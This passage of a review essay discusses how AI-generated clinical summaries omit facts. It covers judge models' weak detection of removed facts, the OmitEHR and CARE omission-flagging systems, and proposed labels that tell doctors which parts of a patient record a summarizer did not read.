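*A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026) tested an extreme case, a system that builds summaries entirely from sentences copied from the notes. Its summaries scored a perfect 1.000 for support by the source, but they covered only 20.5% of the findings in radiology reports and 14.6% of those in notes from hospital stays. These are rough automated measures that clinicians did not validate, but because every sentence was copied, the support score would have been perfect whatever the system left out.

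Asking a judge model to look for omissions as well does not help much. Fox and colleagues made pairs of consultation notes that were identical except for one planted error, which was a removed, added or altered fact. They then measured how often a judge model that had the transcript scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50.

Across eight versions of the judge, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones. Four of the eight had explicit instructions to check for missing information. The judges were allowed little reasoning, so they might do better under other settings, but a model from a different company showed the same gap.

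The researchers suggest that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to check. Results improved when a system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, detected 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both versions missed most of the flawed notes, and a patient record would be much longer than a consultation transcript.

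People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. This counts against the idea that omissions are always harder for a reader to spot. The difference in difficulty probably grows with the length of the record, because a reader can check a cited claim with one click but has to search the whole record for a missing fact.

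Roberts and colleagues argue that people must do some of the checking, because a model that could reliably tell what a summary lacks could also have written the complete summary. This is a good reason to distrust an automated judge that nobody has compared with clinicians. But a hospital testing a system can spend far more computing time on each record than a doctor can wait for in clinic, so a slow check could still find facts that a fast summary missed.

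### Flagging likely omissions for the reader

Two recent systems search the source text for important sentences that the summary does not cover. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on past hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician's summary would reflect. For a new stay, the small model picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers them. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

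Two clinicians reviewed the top ten flagged sentences for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one clinician judged 5.64 of the ten to be meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 2.84. For 24 of the 25 summaries, they agreed on at least one omission. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation of each sentence's context, which may have influenced them, and the review included no decoy sentences to test how readily they would call something an omission.

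Lin and colleagues could not measure how much their system missed. That would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per stay, which was beyond their budget. The system also learns from what clinicians included in the past, so it may overlook the same things they did.

The CARE system, by Bedi and colleagues, uses a language model to score every source sentence for importance and for coverage by the summary. It sets its thresholds on labelled examples so that, on average, no more than 15% of the omissions in a document go unflagged. In a study with three clinicians, the clinicians marked 50.4% of omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, the clinicians and CARE marked 79.0%, with no increase in review time. In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions fell by a similar amount with and without CARE, so the flags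 may not have made the final text more complete.

Long documents are a greater problem. To meet its target on hospital stays, discharge records and research articles, CARE had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences. For the discharge records, that was about 236 of 359 sentences, and reviewing that many is hardly quicker than reading the whole record. This is good evidence for the third step of Roberts and colleagues' argument, at least with current methods.

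Such systems also need access to the whole record. A checker that receives only the retrieved passages can find what the model left out of them, but not what the search missed.

### Stating what was not read

A system can report which parts of the record it did not read, even though it cannot list the facts it missed. *EHRSummarizer* (Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a label for each type of data, such as allergies or procedures.

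| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Present | The system found data and summarised it |
| Queried-empty | It looked and found no entries |
| Unavailable | The hospital's software does not provide this type of data |
| Error | The request failed or timed out |
| Not queried | The system was not set up to look |

Without labels, all but the first would leave the same blank in a summary, and a doctor could read that blank as meaning that the patient has no allergies. Kazemzadeh and colleagues describe a design but report no tests of whether the labels prevent mistakes. Their planned test would compare the summary with the data the system retrieved, so it would not detect a failed search.

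The labels are also too coarse for a system that retrieves passages. If the search finds a penicillin allergy but misses the telephone note about lisinopril, the label "present" is correct but misleading. "Queried-empty" can also mislead, because the structured allergy list may be empty while a note describes a reaction.

A more useful statement would include dates and amounts, such as "Read 60 of 840 passages. No notes from before December 2024. Documents from other hospitals not searched." The software can produce this from its logs, without prompting the model to list what it read. Physicians at UC San Diego chose the notes for each summary themselves and often commented on the token limit, which suggests that doctors notice a gap when they know which notes the tool has read. A hospital could test such statements by planting a fact, such as the reaction to lisinopril, in the older notes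 and measuring how often doctors who see the statement open those notes and find it.
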